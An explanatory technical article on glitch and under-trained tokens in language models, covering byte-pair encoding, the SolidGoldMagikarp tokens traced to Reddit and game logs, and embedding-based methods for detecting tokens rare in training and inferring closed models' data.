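# Under-trained and glitch tokens as evidence of what closed language models were trained on

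## How a token can be in the vocabulary but missing from training

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model mishandles. Asked to repeat it, the model may write a different word, misspell it or change the subject. Many glitch tokens are also under-trained, meaning that they appeared rarely or never in the model's training text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. When a user writes "fort awesome" as two words, the model describes an icon library. Without the space, the same letters form a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. The paper also cites reports of glitch tokens in recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

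Such tokens are also useful because companies rarely disclose the data behind their strongest models. They often publish the vocabulary, however, because customers want to estimate what a query will cost, as *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out. The vocabulary is built from one body of text and the model is trained on another, so a token that was common in the first and rare in the second carries some information about both. How much it reveals about each depends on how the vocabulary was built.

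### Tokens, embeddings and byte-pair encoding

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which range from a single byte to a long phrase, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256 entries. Each number selects one row in a large table. The model receives only this row, called the token's input embedding, and not the token's spelling. To predict the next token, the model uses a table of output embeddings to score every entry in the vocabulary. (Some models use the same table for both purposes.) The rows start with arbitrary values, and an input embedding comes to represent its token only through occurrences of that token in the training text.

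Nearly all current models get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994 that researchers later adapted to language. The algorithm takes a sample of text, called the tokenizer corpus, and splits it into words and the words into bytes. It then counts every adjacent pair, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds that merge to the end of a merge list. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order of the list.

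A toy example shows how an obscure string gets into the vocabulary. The tokenizer corpus has 47 words: "the" 20 times, "zyqo" 12 times, "ten" 9 times and "hen" 6 times. "Zyqo" is a forum user's name and appears in only two threads, while each "ten" comes from a separate document. The vocabulary starts with the eight different letters in these words, and the developer wants thirteen entries. When pairs tie, the leftmost is merged first.

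| Join | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 26 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 20 | the |
| 3 | z + y | 12 | zy |
| 4 | zy + q | 12 | zyq |
| 5 | zyq + o | 12 | zyqo |

The first count is 26 because "h" comes before "e" in both "the" and "hen". The vocabulary is full after the fifth join. "Ten" is still three separate letters, even though it occurs in more documents than the username, because BPE counts occurrences regardless of which documents they come from.

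When the tokenizer encodes the same corpus, it produces "the" 20 times, "zyqo" 12 times and "he" 6 times, in "hen". It never produces "zy" or "zyq". BPE created these intermediate fragments while building up the username, and standard BPE never deletes a token. *Scaffold-BPE* (2024) calls them scaffold tokens. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for them, R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), where F₁ is the number of times a token appears in the finished encoding and F₂ is the number of times it was merged into a longer token. The ratio is 6/26, or 0.23, for "he" and 0/12, or 0, for "zyq".

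If the developer then trains a model on a corpus that leaves out the forum, neither "zyqo" nor its fragments occur in training. If the corpus includes the forum, the model is trained on "zyqo", but the fragments occur as separate tokens only where somebody mistypes the name as "zyqq". A fragment can therefore lack training even when the developer uses exactly the same text to build the tokenizer and train the model.

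Sun and colleagues found that fragments are common in six widely used tokenizers. They examined only tokens in plain Latin characters, and combined the ratio with a second test to avoid counting useful word parts such as "re". Fragments made up between 4 and 10 per cent of these Latin-character tokens. In o200k_base, OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4o and later models, 10,337 tokens, or 8 per cent, counted as fragments. The study took its token frequencies from C4, a public collection of web text, so it estimates which tokens are rare on the English-language web, and only indirectly which were rare in OpenAI's data.

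Some tokens in code tokenizers also come from a single project or document. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, built a tokenizer from source code and found "FHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants" among the first 5,000 merges, although both occur in only one project. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, could trace several tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for code, to their origin because its tokenizer corpus is public. Several long under-trained tokens come from one document that repeats mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect, comes from a list of solutions to a word game.

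### Why the two corpora differ

A tokenizer's corpus can differ from the model's training corpus even when it is a random sample of it. Chizhov and colleagues trained a tokenizer on 0.25 per cent of a code collection and a small model, with 100 million parameters, on text from the whole collection. Each file in the sample made up a share of it 400 times as large as its share of the full collection. They prompted the model to repeat the 646 tokens with the most suspicious embeddings, and it failed on 640. When they changed the BPE rule to favour joins that occur in many repositories and programming languages, it failed on only 44 out of 646. This is good evidence that concentration in a few sources was the main cause, at least for code and a small model. The remaining failures were mostly fragments of common words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN".

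The gap between vocabulary and training data is wider when a model reuses another model's tokenizer. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, was trained on The Pile, the same public text collection used to build its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo tested the 993 tokens that looked least trained and confirmed 10 as under-trained. OLMo, another open model, reuses that tokenizer but was trained on different data, and the same procedure confirmed about 175 of 993. The two models differ in other ways, such as how training treats the embeddings of tokens absent from the data, so the change of data may not explain the whole difference. Still, Land and Bartolo report the same pattern across model families. The models with the most under-trained tokens include those that reused a large vocabulary and were trained from scratch on different data.

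A developer may also build the tokenizer first and clean the data afterwards. Deleting duplicate pages, spam or an entire website then removes strings that already have tokens. For closed models, this explanation is usually a conjecture. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-4o's vocabulary contains under-trained tokens apparently derived from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. Filtering out spam after building the tokenizer would produce such tokens, but so would building the tokenizer from a different web crawl than the one used to train the model.

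Differences in text normalisation are easier to recognise because they affect whole classes of characters. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line break appears untrained, including the tab and the carriage return, which suggests that a step in preparing the training text removed or converted them. The vocabulary of Yi-9B, a Chinese-English model, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that mishandled line breaks in the tokenizer corpus left the stray "n".

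Finally, some entries do not come from the original BPE run. Developers reserve placeholders for later use, add symbols by hand or extend a vocabulary for new languages. Alibaba's Qwen models extend OpenAI's older cl100k vocabulary from about 100,000 entries to more than 150,000. The added entries include Korean characters that are typographically valid but do not occur in normal text. In Qwen1.5-32B, 2,450 of 2,966 tested tokens failed Land and Bartolo's check.

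### Under-trained, untrained and glitch tokens

Land and Bartolo call a token under-trained if it was nearly or entirely absent from training, and untrained only if there is a clear indication that it never appeared in the training data. Both terms describe a token's training history, whereas "glitch token" describes how a model behaves when given the token. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) count a token as a glitch token if a model fails any of three tasks: repeating it, spelling it out with hyphens, or giving its length in characters. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 entries in three vocabularies. Others, including Land and Bartolo, use "glitch token" for under-trained tokens, and so assume that the two sets are the same.

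Not every glitch token is under-trained. Using three tasks, Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 17 per cent of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in the closely related Llama 3 8B. They tested just the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained only if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent in prompts designed to elicit it, but this can hardly explain a fortyfold difference. A model may have read a word many times in training and still miscount its letters. A token can also fail Land and Bartolo's test despite appearing in training. The embeddings of the marker that opens a text in AI21's Jamba model show that it occurred in training, yet the model never gave it a probability above roughly one in a hundred million. This is probably because the marker only ever appears as input,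 so the model was never trained to output it.

Models that share a vocabulary may also differ in which tokens are under-trained, though the evidence for this is weaker. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The smaller model failed on 3,161 of the 5,117 tokens tested, and the larger on 800. The larger model may be able to copy tokens that rarely appeared in its training data. It may also have been trained on more text, so that fewer of its tokens were rare to begin with.

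### Unreachable tokens and partial characters

Some tokens can lack training for reasons unrelated to the content of any corpus, so they need separate treatment. One kind is the unreachable token, a vocabulary entry that the tokenizer never produces from text. A token is unreachable if turning it into its string and encoding that string again gives a different token or sequence. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens when developers extend a vocabulary. Suppose a tokenizer splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" to the vocabulary changes nothing, because the tokenizer applies its existing merge rules first, and these still produce "inform" and "ation". In the paper's tests on four tokenizers and 70 languages, this naive method left an average of 3.6 to 10.5 per cent of the added tokens unreachable,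 depending on the tokenizer and the number of additions. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 emoji tokens, all added by hand, are unreachable and clearly untrained.

The test can be misleading. Some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, look up a whole word in the vocabulary before they try any joins, so a token that no sequence of joins can build may still occur in practice. Purason and colleagues turn this lookup off because the test would be meaningless with it on. A tokenizer may also change after training. OLMo's has more than 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, but many of them did occur in the training data. Land and Bartolo attribute this partly to an update of the software library.

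Partial UTF-8 tokens are pieces of characters. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, writes an unaccented Latin letter as one byte and most other characters as two to four. BPE joins bytes, so it can turn the first two bytes of a three-byte character into a token that does not correspond to any text on its own. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. If a vocabulary includes them anyway, those tokens are certain to be untrained, and researchers use them as a reference when looking for other untrained tokens.

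Land and Bartolo leave both kinds out of their search, partly because nobody can type such a token into a prompt as ordinary text and ask the model to repeat it. More important for inferring what data a model was trained on, an unreachable token would be absent from training no matter what the developer had put into the corpus.

### Three claims and the access they need

Suppose an outsider finds the username "zyqo" in the published vocabulary of a closed model, and the model cannot repeat it. Concluding that the company trained on that user's posts would conflate three claims: that the string was frequent in the tokenizer corpus, that its token was rare in the training corpus, and that the string was present in the training corpus.

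A token's presence in the vocabulary is nearly sufficient evidence that its string was frequent in the tokenizer corpus, except for tokens added by hand. If the token is a fragment, it is evidence for the longer string it came from. Each pair in a merge list was the most frequent pair at its step, and Hayase and colleagues use this to estimate how much of a tokenizer corpus was code or was in a given language. A string can be frequent without being widespread, as the StarCoder2 document shows. The corpus may also belong to a different company from the one that trained the model. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list from GPT-3.5's, so a username among them is evidence about OpenAI's tokenizer corpus.

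Showing that a token was rare in the training corpus requires evidence from the model, or a count if the corpus is public. With open weights, a researcher can use the embeddings to compute an indicator of how little training each token received. Without them, the researcher can only test the model's behaviour. Well-trained tokens also fail some tasks, so a failure is weak evidence unless comparable ordinary tokens pass the same test. Even then, the finding applies only to the token, and the string may still appear in the corpus. In the toy corpus, the letters z-y-q occur in sequence twelve times, but the token "zyq" never occurs.

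A dispute about whether a company used somebody's text depends on whether the string was in the training corpus, and a glitch doesn't establish that, because a token that was rare in training may never have occurred there at all. The string may still have been present, inside a longer token or in a spelling that the tokenizer splits differently, but showing this takes other evidence. Tokens that work provide better evidence. Land and Bartolo noticed that the placeholder for a masked word, which one would expect to be untrained, often shows signs of training. They think the likely reason is that code repositories and guides to language models mention it in plain text. Similarly, an embedding that has clearly received training would show that "zyqo" had occurred. An outsider who can see only the model's text output would have to get it to produce something about the user that it could hardly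 have learned elsewhere. This is a problem of membership inference, which means trying to decide whether a particular text was in the training data.

What an outsider can measure therefore depends on what the developer releases. The levels in the table can be combined. For example, o200k_base is public and OpenAI sells access to models that use it, so an outsider can pick suspicious strings from the vocabulary and test them on those models.

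| Access | What an outsider can measure | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Embeddings of every token; exact probabilities for any prompt | Rarity of a token in training; for a token with clear signs of training, presence of its string |
| Public vocabulary, closed weights | Order of the tokens; likely fragments; unreachable tokens | Frequency in the tokenizer corpus |
| API with probabilities | How likely the model is to produce a given token when asked to repeat it | Rarity in training, indirectly |
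| API with text only | Whether the model copies a string correctly; what it writes about it | Rarity in training, weakly; presence only through membership inference |

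## The first cases: anomalous tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins, two researchers on an AI safety training programme, came across tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), the second of three posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the technical details. The researchers had been developing a way to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. The method works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings, so they checked this in two models with public weights, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary.

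For the check, Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. Most of the groups made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to each centre, they kept finding the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading space is part of the first two tokens.) These tokens seldom belonged to the group whose centre they were near. In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 model, these were the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

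OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, but GPT-3 used GPT-2's vocabulary, so the researchers could test the same strings by prompting. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT wrote "distribute". Others had noticed this token too. In the online exchange *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2 February 2023), one user calls it a favourite, and another mentions using such errors to tell which models are related.

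To search systematically, the pair asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They discarded those it copied correctly, ignoring differences in capitals and quotation marks. They then gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which cut the number to 374. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused", a division they acknowledged was a matter of judgement, and later added a few to the first group. The procedure dropped any token that only one of the two models mishandled.

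### How the models failed

GPT-3 often responded to a truly weird token as if it had not heard or understood the request. In other cases it wrote an unrelated word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline", or spelled one out letter by letter. A few responses were insults, such as "You're a jerk" for "StreamerBot". Prompting with one glitch token could also produce another that the model would not write when asked for it directly. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15 per cent of many thousands of responses contained "newcom", an ordinary piece of "newcomer" that the model could repeat without trouble. They could not explain this.

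The responses also varied even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so that the model would always choose the most probable next token. For example, " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. The researchers guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable and that tiny rounding errors decided between them. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the probabilities, and users had also seen some variation at temperature 0 with ordinary prompts.

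Some readers looked for hidden meaning in the stranger responses. One gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked for a sentence that the language's inventor might use to describe itself. GPT-3 answered with a sentence about a powerful being spreading code across the universe. When another person sent the same request without any tokens, GPT-3 produced a similar statement about a sentient being, so the wording of the prompt probably caused the first answer.

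ChatGPT changed while the researchers were studying it. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", it at first replied "Followers", then a couple of weeks later "406", and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark. On 14 February 2023 the researchers reported that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although they could still get strange output from GPT-3 through OpenAI's developer tools. They inferred the patch from ChatGPT's behaviour, so they could not tell what OpenAI had changed. Because ChatGPT has changed, nobody can repeat the earlier tests on it.

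Rumbelow and Watkins ran the best-controlled test in the series on the open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Because these models had not been trained to follow instructions, they showed them three strings with correct copies and then a fourth string to copy. They tested 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings.

| Model | Anomalous tokens copied (of 85) | Words copied (of 100) | Nonsense strings copied (of 100) |
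|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, although these were at least as unfamiliar as "EStreamFrame", so an odd spelling is not enough to cause the failure. The tokenizer splits such strings into several short, common tokens. Model size doesn't explain the failure either, since GPT-J is much larger than GPT-2 XL and did far worse on the anomalous tokens.

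### Why distance from the centroid was a poor guide

The researchers' original clue, closeness to the centroid, failed in GPT-2 XL, where the anomalous tokens tended to be as far from the centroid as possible. " TheNitrome" was 3.32 from the centroid, compared with an average of 1.84 for all tokens, and the closest tokens were common words such as "It" and "been". The clue was unreliable even within GPT-2 small, where "quickShip" was among the tokens closest to the centroid but "inventoryQuantity" and "isSpecialOrderable", from the same web-shop code, were among the farthest.

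One explanation starts from the random values that every embedding has before training. Suppose a token never occurs and its embedding x keeps those values. The squared distance from x to the centroid c is

|x − c|² = |x|² − 2x·c + |c|².

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the middle term is small. With GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, x·c would typically be about 4 per cent of |x||c|. The distance then depends almost entirely on the length of x, which depends on how large the developer made the starting values. Untrained tokens would be closer to the centroid than trained ones if those values were small, and farther away if they were large. Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested that different starting values might explain the contrast between models.

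This argument applies better to GPT-J than to GPT-2. GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, so an input embedding can remain unchanged if its token never occurs. GPT-2 uses one table for both, so even an absent token's embedding changes, because training lowers that token's score each time the model learns to predict another. But both GPT-2 models have this design, so it cannot by itself explain why their anomalous tokens ended up at opposite extremes.

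Geometry also explains why the odd tokens seemed related to everything. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, they appeared among the nearest neighbours of almost any token, including "newcom", where their presence at first looked significant. A reader identified this as hubness, a known effect in which a few points become near neighbours of many others as the number of dimensions grows. Points close to the centroid are especially likely to become hubs.

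### Where the strings came from

The third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, tries to trace each string to a source. Its best-known finding is that six of the glitch tokens match usernames from r/counting, a Reddit community whose members take turns posting the next whole number. The usernames are SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks, Adinida and davidjl123, though the token for the last lacks the digits. All six appear on the Hall of Counters, a chart that ranks the community's most active members. Six matches with such unusual names leave little doubt that the tokens refer to these users.

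It is less certain how the names entered the tokenizer corpus. They could have come from the members' comments, from the chart, or from a GitHub project that kept the chart up to date. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) favours a collection of Reddit text, partly because "GoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" have ID numbers close to those of three-digit numbers such as "412". The closeness of the IDs is weak evidence, because GPT-2 numbered its tokens in the order of the merges. Neighbouring IDs mean that two pairs had similar counts when BPE joined them, which unrelated strings can also have.

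The evidence for the other origins varies a good deal.

| Examples | Proposed origin | Strength of the identification |
|---|---|---|
| "quickShip", "catentry", "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | Code of a web-shop page selling a dress | Strong: the page accounts for about a dozen tokens |
| "srfN", "istg", "sqor" | Files from the game *Kerbal Space Program* | Strong: all three occur in one saved game |
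| "ForgeModLoader", "MpServer", "UCHIJ" | Logs from the game *Minecraft* | Strong: the strings occur in such logs |
| " Leilan", "TAMADRA", " Mechdragon" | The Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons* | Strong as a group, though Leilan is also part of the name of an archaeological site |
| " petertodd", " gmaxwell" | Two Bitcoin developers | Strong for the people; nobody knows why the names were so frequent |
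| "?????-?????-" | Unknown | None |

Even the strong identifications name a kind of text, not the particular files that OpenAI used. A web search for a single string could easily mislead. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces "cffffcc" to YouTube playlists and "EngineDebug" to a cheat for an obscure paintball game. *Glitch Token Catalog*, a later post on the same forum, revises both by searching OpenWebText, an outside reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. It connects "cffffcc" with colour codes in *World of Warcraft* chat, and "EngineDebug" with error logs from games that use the Unity engine. These explanations are better because they rest on the text around the strings or around closely related strings, but "cffffcc" itself does not occur in OpenWebText.

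One of the r/counting names caused errors again in June 2023. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reported that GPT-4 repeated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He thought it might refer to davidjl123, who headed an r/counting ranking with 163,477 posts. *Hall of Side Threads*, one of r/counting's own spreadsheets, lists davidjl123 as a creator, which confirms that the account belonged to that community.

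Willison gives the token's ID as 23282 and supposes it dates from GPT-2. But GPT-4's new vocabulary has its own numbering, so an ID from the old list would not show that GPT-4 encodes the name as one token. If it does, the name was also frequent in the corpus used to train the newer tokenizer. Willison presumes the posts ended up in older training data, but the errors alone cannot confirm this.

### Were the tokens rare in training?

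Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the failures arose partly because OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text and then trained its models on a more carefully selected collection, which left out many of the forum threads, game logs and shop pages. They could not check this because they had no access to either corpus.

*Glitch Token Catalog* provides a partial test. Its author ran GPT-2's tokenizer over OpenWebText and counted how many of the 20,610 files contained each token. Most of the known glitch tokens were rare. "catentry" appeared in 4 files and "UCHIJ" in 5, while "EStreamFrame", "assetsadobe" and "?????-?????-" did not appear at all. Many other tokens with very low counts also behaved like glitch tokens when the author tried them. This supports the explanation for GPT-2, though a reconstruction may lack text that OpenAI had. It is weaker evidence for GPT-3, whose training data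 was different. (Researchers later counted under-trained tokens in GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 from the models themselves.)

Some tokens on the list were common, however. The punctuation token ".[" occurred in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in references from Wikipedia. Others were frequent but came mostly from one website or file. The token for a 64-character run of the garbled letters "ÃÂ" occurred 9,468 times, always in text from one website. The token "@#&", usually part of a censored swear word, occurred more than 3,000 times in one file and only 32 times in the other 24 files that contained it.

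The catalogue therefore argues that OpenAI probably did not exclude most glitch tokens from training. On this view, a model learns to ignore a token that does not help it predict the text that follows, and so has no useful information about that token when a prompt asks about it. Models do sometimes respond as if such a token were absent. When a user asked ChatGPT to repeat "2+5=ertodd", it wrote "2+5=7". But an untrained embedding might have the same effect, so the example does not show which explanation is right. The catalogue's account is more convincing for the garbled letters, which occurred thousands of times, than for "EStreamFrame", which may never have occurred, so glitch tokens may have more than one cause.

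Pieces of common words are a separate class of token, and they can fail even when the two corpora don't differ. Most of the 241 "merely confused" tokens belong to this class. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", which suggests that it had associated the fragments with the full words. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* examines " practition", an intermediate fragment of " practitioner" that GPT-2 mishandled. It occurred only 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings or where a line break had split the word. The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain it. However, GPT-2 handled " volunte" normally, although that fragment is also uncommon.

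The list of 133 truly weird tokens also counts fragments of longer tokens separately. " TheNitrome" has the ID 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" has 42090, so BPE made the longer token immediately after the shorter one. The string "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" and its pieces account for five tokens on the list. The list therefore represents far fewer than 133 independent cases of text that was frequent in one corpus and rare in the other.

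This episode best supports the first of the three claims an outsider might make about such a string, that it was frequent in the tokenizer corpus. The evidence for this is the string's presence in the vocabulary, and the models' errors add nothing to it. The copying tests and the OpenWebText counts make the second claim, that the token was rare in training, likely for many of the GPT-2 strings. For GPT-3, the evidence is mainly the model's behaviour, and nobody could count how many of the identifications were right without OpenAI's data.

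Only a few tokens provide evidence for the third claim, that the string was present in the training corpus. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, for words associated with each glitch token. For " gmaxwell" it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", which fit the developer Greg Maxwell, so its training text probably included his username in discussions of Bitcoin. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the list began with "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate". These are near-synonyms of "distribute", the word ChatGPT had wrongly substituted for the name, and are not evidence that either model was trained on text about the Reddit user.

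## How rare tokens show in a model's weights

The first searches for glitch tokens used an embedding's distance from the centroid, which proved unreliable. Land and Bartolo instead considered how training changes the embedding of a token that never occurs in the data. They expected its output embedding to move in the same direction as those of other absent tokens, and its input embedding to shrink. They argue for both effects in words, but the mathematical derivation is short.

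### Why output embeddings drift together

At each position in the training text, the model condenses what it has read so far into a list of numbers h, the hidden state. The score of token i is the product wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is the token's output embedding. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

If c is the token that actually comes next, training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c. Written out, this is

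L = −w_c·h + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

To see how training changes a given embedding, differentiate L with respect to wᵢ. The first term contributes −h if i is the correct token and nothing otherwise, while the second contributes pᵢh. The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h,

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each training step moves the embedding a little way against its gradient. The correct token's embedding moves towards h, and every other embedding moves away from h by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave that token.

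A token that is absent from the training corpus is never correct, so its embedding only ever moves away. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, its value after T steps is

wᵢ(T) = wᵢ(0) − η Σₜ pᵢ(t)h(t).

Training subtracts the same hidden states from the weights of every absent token. Only the probabilities pᵢ(t) can differ between these tokens, and they start out almost equal because the model's initial weights are random.

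Suppose, for example, that the hidden state has two dimensions and is (2, 1) half the time and (2, −1) the other half, the learning rate is 0.1, and the model gives each absent token a probability of 0.01 throughout. Over 1,000 steps the second coordinates cancel and each absent embedding moves by (−2, 0). An embedding that started at (0.02, −0.01) ends at (−1.98, −0.01), and one that started at (−0.01, 0.03) ends at (−2.01, 0.03). The angle between them shrinks from 135 degrees to about one degree.

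In real training, the probability of an absent token falls as the model learns to avoid it, which weakens the push. Adam, the rule most developers use to turn gradients into updates, partly makes up for this by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients. The effect also depends on the average hidden state being well away from zero, since pushes in random directions would cancel. Land and Bartolo cite earlier work showing that embeddings shift in a common direction during training. They add that a shared direction helps the model, because if the hidden state always contains a fixed component, embeddings that point against it get very low scores in every context.

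To use this effect, a researcher needs some tokens that are known to be untrained. The average of their output embeddings gives a reference vector,

u = (1/n) Σ wᵢ, summed over the n reference tokens,

and the indicator is the cosine distance of each token from it:

Cᵢ = 1 − (wᵢ·u) / (|wᵢ||u|).

The distance is 0 for a vector that points the same way as u, 1 for a perpendicular one and 2 for an opposite one. The lower the distance, the less trained the token appears to be. Reference tokens can be byte values that never occur in valid text, or placeholders that the developer reserved but did not use. Some models also have more rows than tokens. GPT-J has 50,400 rows for a vocabulary of 50,257, so 143 rows belong to no token.

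### Why unused input embeddings shrink

Input embeddings behave differently if the model keeps them in a separate table. The model reads a token's row only when the token occurs, so at every other step the gradient for that row is exactly zero. The one thing that can still change it is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at each step to stop them growing too large. In its usual form, an unused input embedding x changes by

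x ← (1 − ηλ)x,

where λ is the strength of the decay. After T steps its length, or norm, is

|x(T)| = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ|x(0)| ≈ e^(−ηλT)|x(0)|.

With a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and a decay strength of 0.1, each step removes 0.003 per cent of the embedding's norm, so about 5 per cent (e⁻³) remains after 100,000 steps. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, its norm falls from about 1.28 to about 0.064. In practice, developers lower the learning rate during training. If it averages half its starting value, about 22 per cent of the norm remains.

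The second indicator is therefore the norm of the input embedding, |xᵢ|, which needs no reference tokens. In most of the models that Land and Bartolo examined, a plot of the indicators has a separate peak near zero, which contains the under-trained tokens.

The norm also carries information about tokens that do occur. Each occurrence changes the embedding and decay shrinks it between occurrences, so a frequent token can keep a longer embedding than a rare one. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the norm does rise with a token's frequency across almost the whole vocabulary. (Very high norms can be informative too, as they are in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI.)

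Because of decay, the norm also reflects recent training more than early training. At the constant rate in the example, an unused embedding loses half its length every 23,000 steps. A token that occurred regularly in the first half of training and never afterwards would end with only 22 per cent of its midpoint norm. If a developer dropped a website from the data halfway through, the norms of its tokens could therefore be much the same as if the site had never been used. A low norm is good evidence that a token was rare, at least late in training, but much weaker evidence that it never occurred.

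A high norm is more conclusive than a low one. If a model keeps its input embeddings in a separate table from its output embeddings, a token's input embedding can grow longer only when the token occurs in training. A token whose norm is far above those of the impossible bytes must therefore have occurred, provided that all of these embeddings started at a similar length and went through the same training.

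### Which indicator suits which model

In models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, Google's Gemma and Cohere's Command R, training keeps pushing an absent token's row away from the hidden states. The row therefore doesn't shrink towards zero, and researchers have to use the cosine distance. For models with separate input and output tables, including Llama, Mistral and OLMo, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by input norm and compute the output indicators for comparison.

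A bias in the final layer can also make absent tokens harder to detect from their output embeddings. In GPT-J and Phi-2, this bias is a learned number added to each token's score, and it is the same in every context. Its gradient is pᵢ − yᵢ, so training can make an absent token improbable by lowering its bias and need not move its output embedding as far. Both models keep input and output embeddings in separate tables, so using the norm of the input embedding avoids this problem.

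Gemma has a different complication, which is that the rows of its table are all very similar. Adding the same vector to every output embedding changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a shared component doesn't harm the model. But it could make every token look close to the reference when measured by cosine distance. Land and Bartolo tried to remove it, first by subtracting the average embedding from every row and then by removing the direction in which the rows vary most. They also tried straight-line distance from the reference vector. The numbers below show how many of each method's candidates they confirmed as under-trained, using the test described next.

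| Model | Cosine distance | Cosine distance after subtracting the average | Straight-line distance | Input norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | tied |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 3,052 | tied |
| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 800 | tied |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 83 | tied |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 60 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 177 | 178 | 179 | 175 |

Subtracting the average helped slightly with Gemma 2B but hurt with Mistral, and removing the main direction lowered the Gemma 2B count to 2,889. The differences are small, so the choice of formula hardly matters for most models. In Mistral, however, the input norm, though convenient, found ten fewer tokens than the cosine distance.

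### Confirming the candidates

An indicator ranks tokens by how likely they are to be under-trained, but it doesn't provide a cutoff. Land and Bartolo therefore prompt the model with the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, leaving out partial characters and tokens that ordinary text can't produce.

Each of three prompts makes the token the obvious thing to write next. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, shows nineteen copies of the token, and stops where the next copy should begin. The second imitates an assistant that explains phrases. It shows the assistant repeating a nonsense string and saying it has no meaning, then asks about the token, so that the answer should begin with the token. The third introduces a phrase repeated without end and writes the token several times in a row. None of the prompts requires a model trained to follow instructions.

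For each prompt the model generates three tokens, always taking the most probable one. At each of the three positions the researchers record the probability of the token under test. This gives nine probabilities, and they confirm the token as under-trained only if the highest of them is below 1 per cent:

max P(token i | prompt k, position t) < 0.01, over k = 1, 2, 3 and t = 1, 2, 3.

Taking the highest value makes the test hard to fail. Models often drop a leading space or merge a punctuation mark with the quotation mark beside it, which a single prompt could count as a failure. The three prompts use different quotation marks and spacing, so an ordinary token is likely to get a high probability in at least one.

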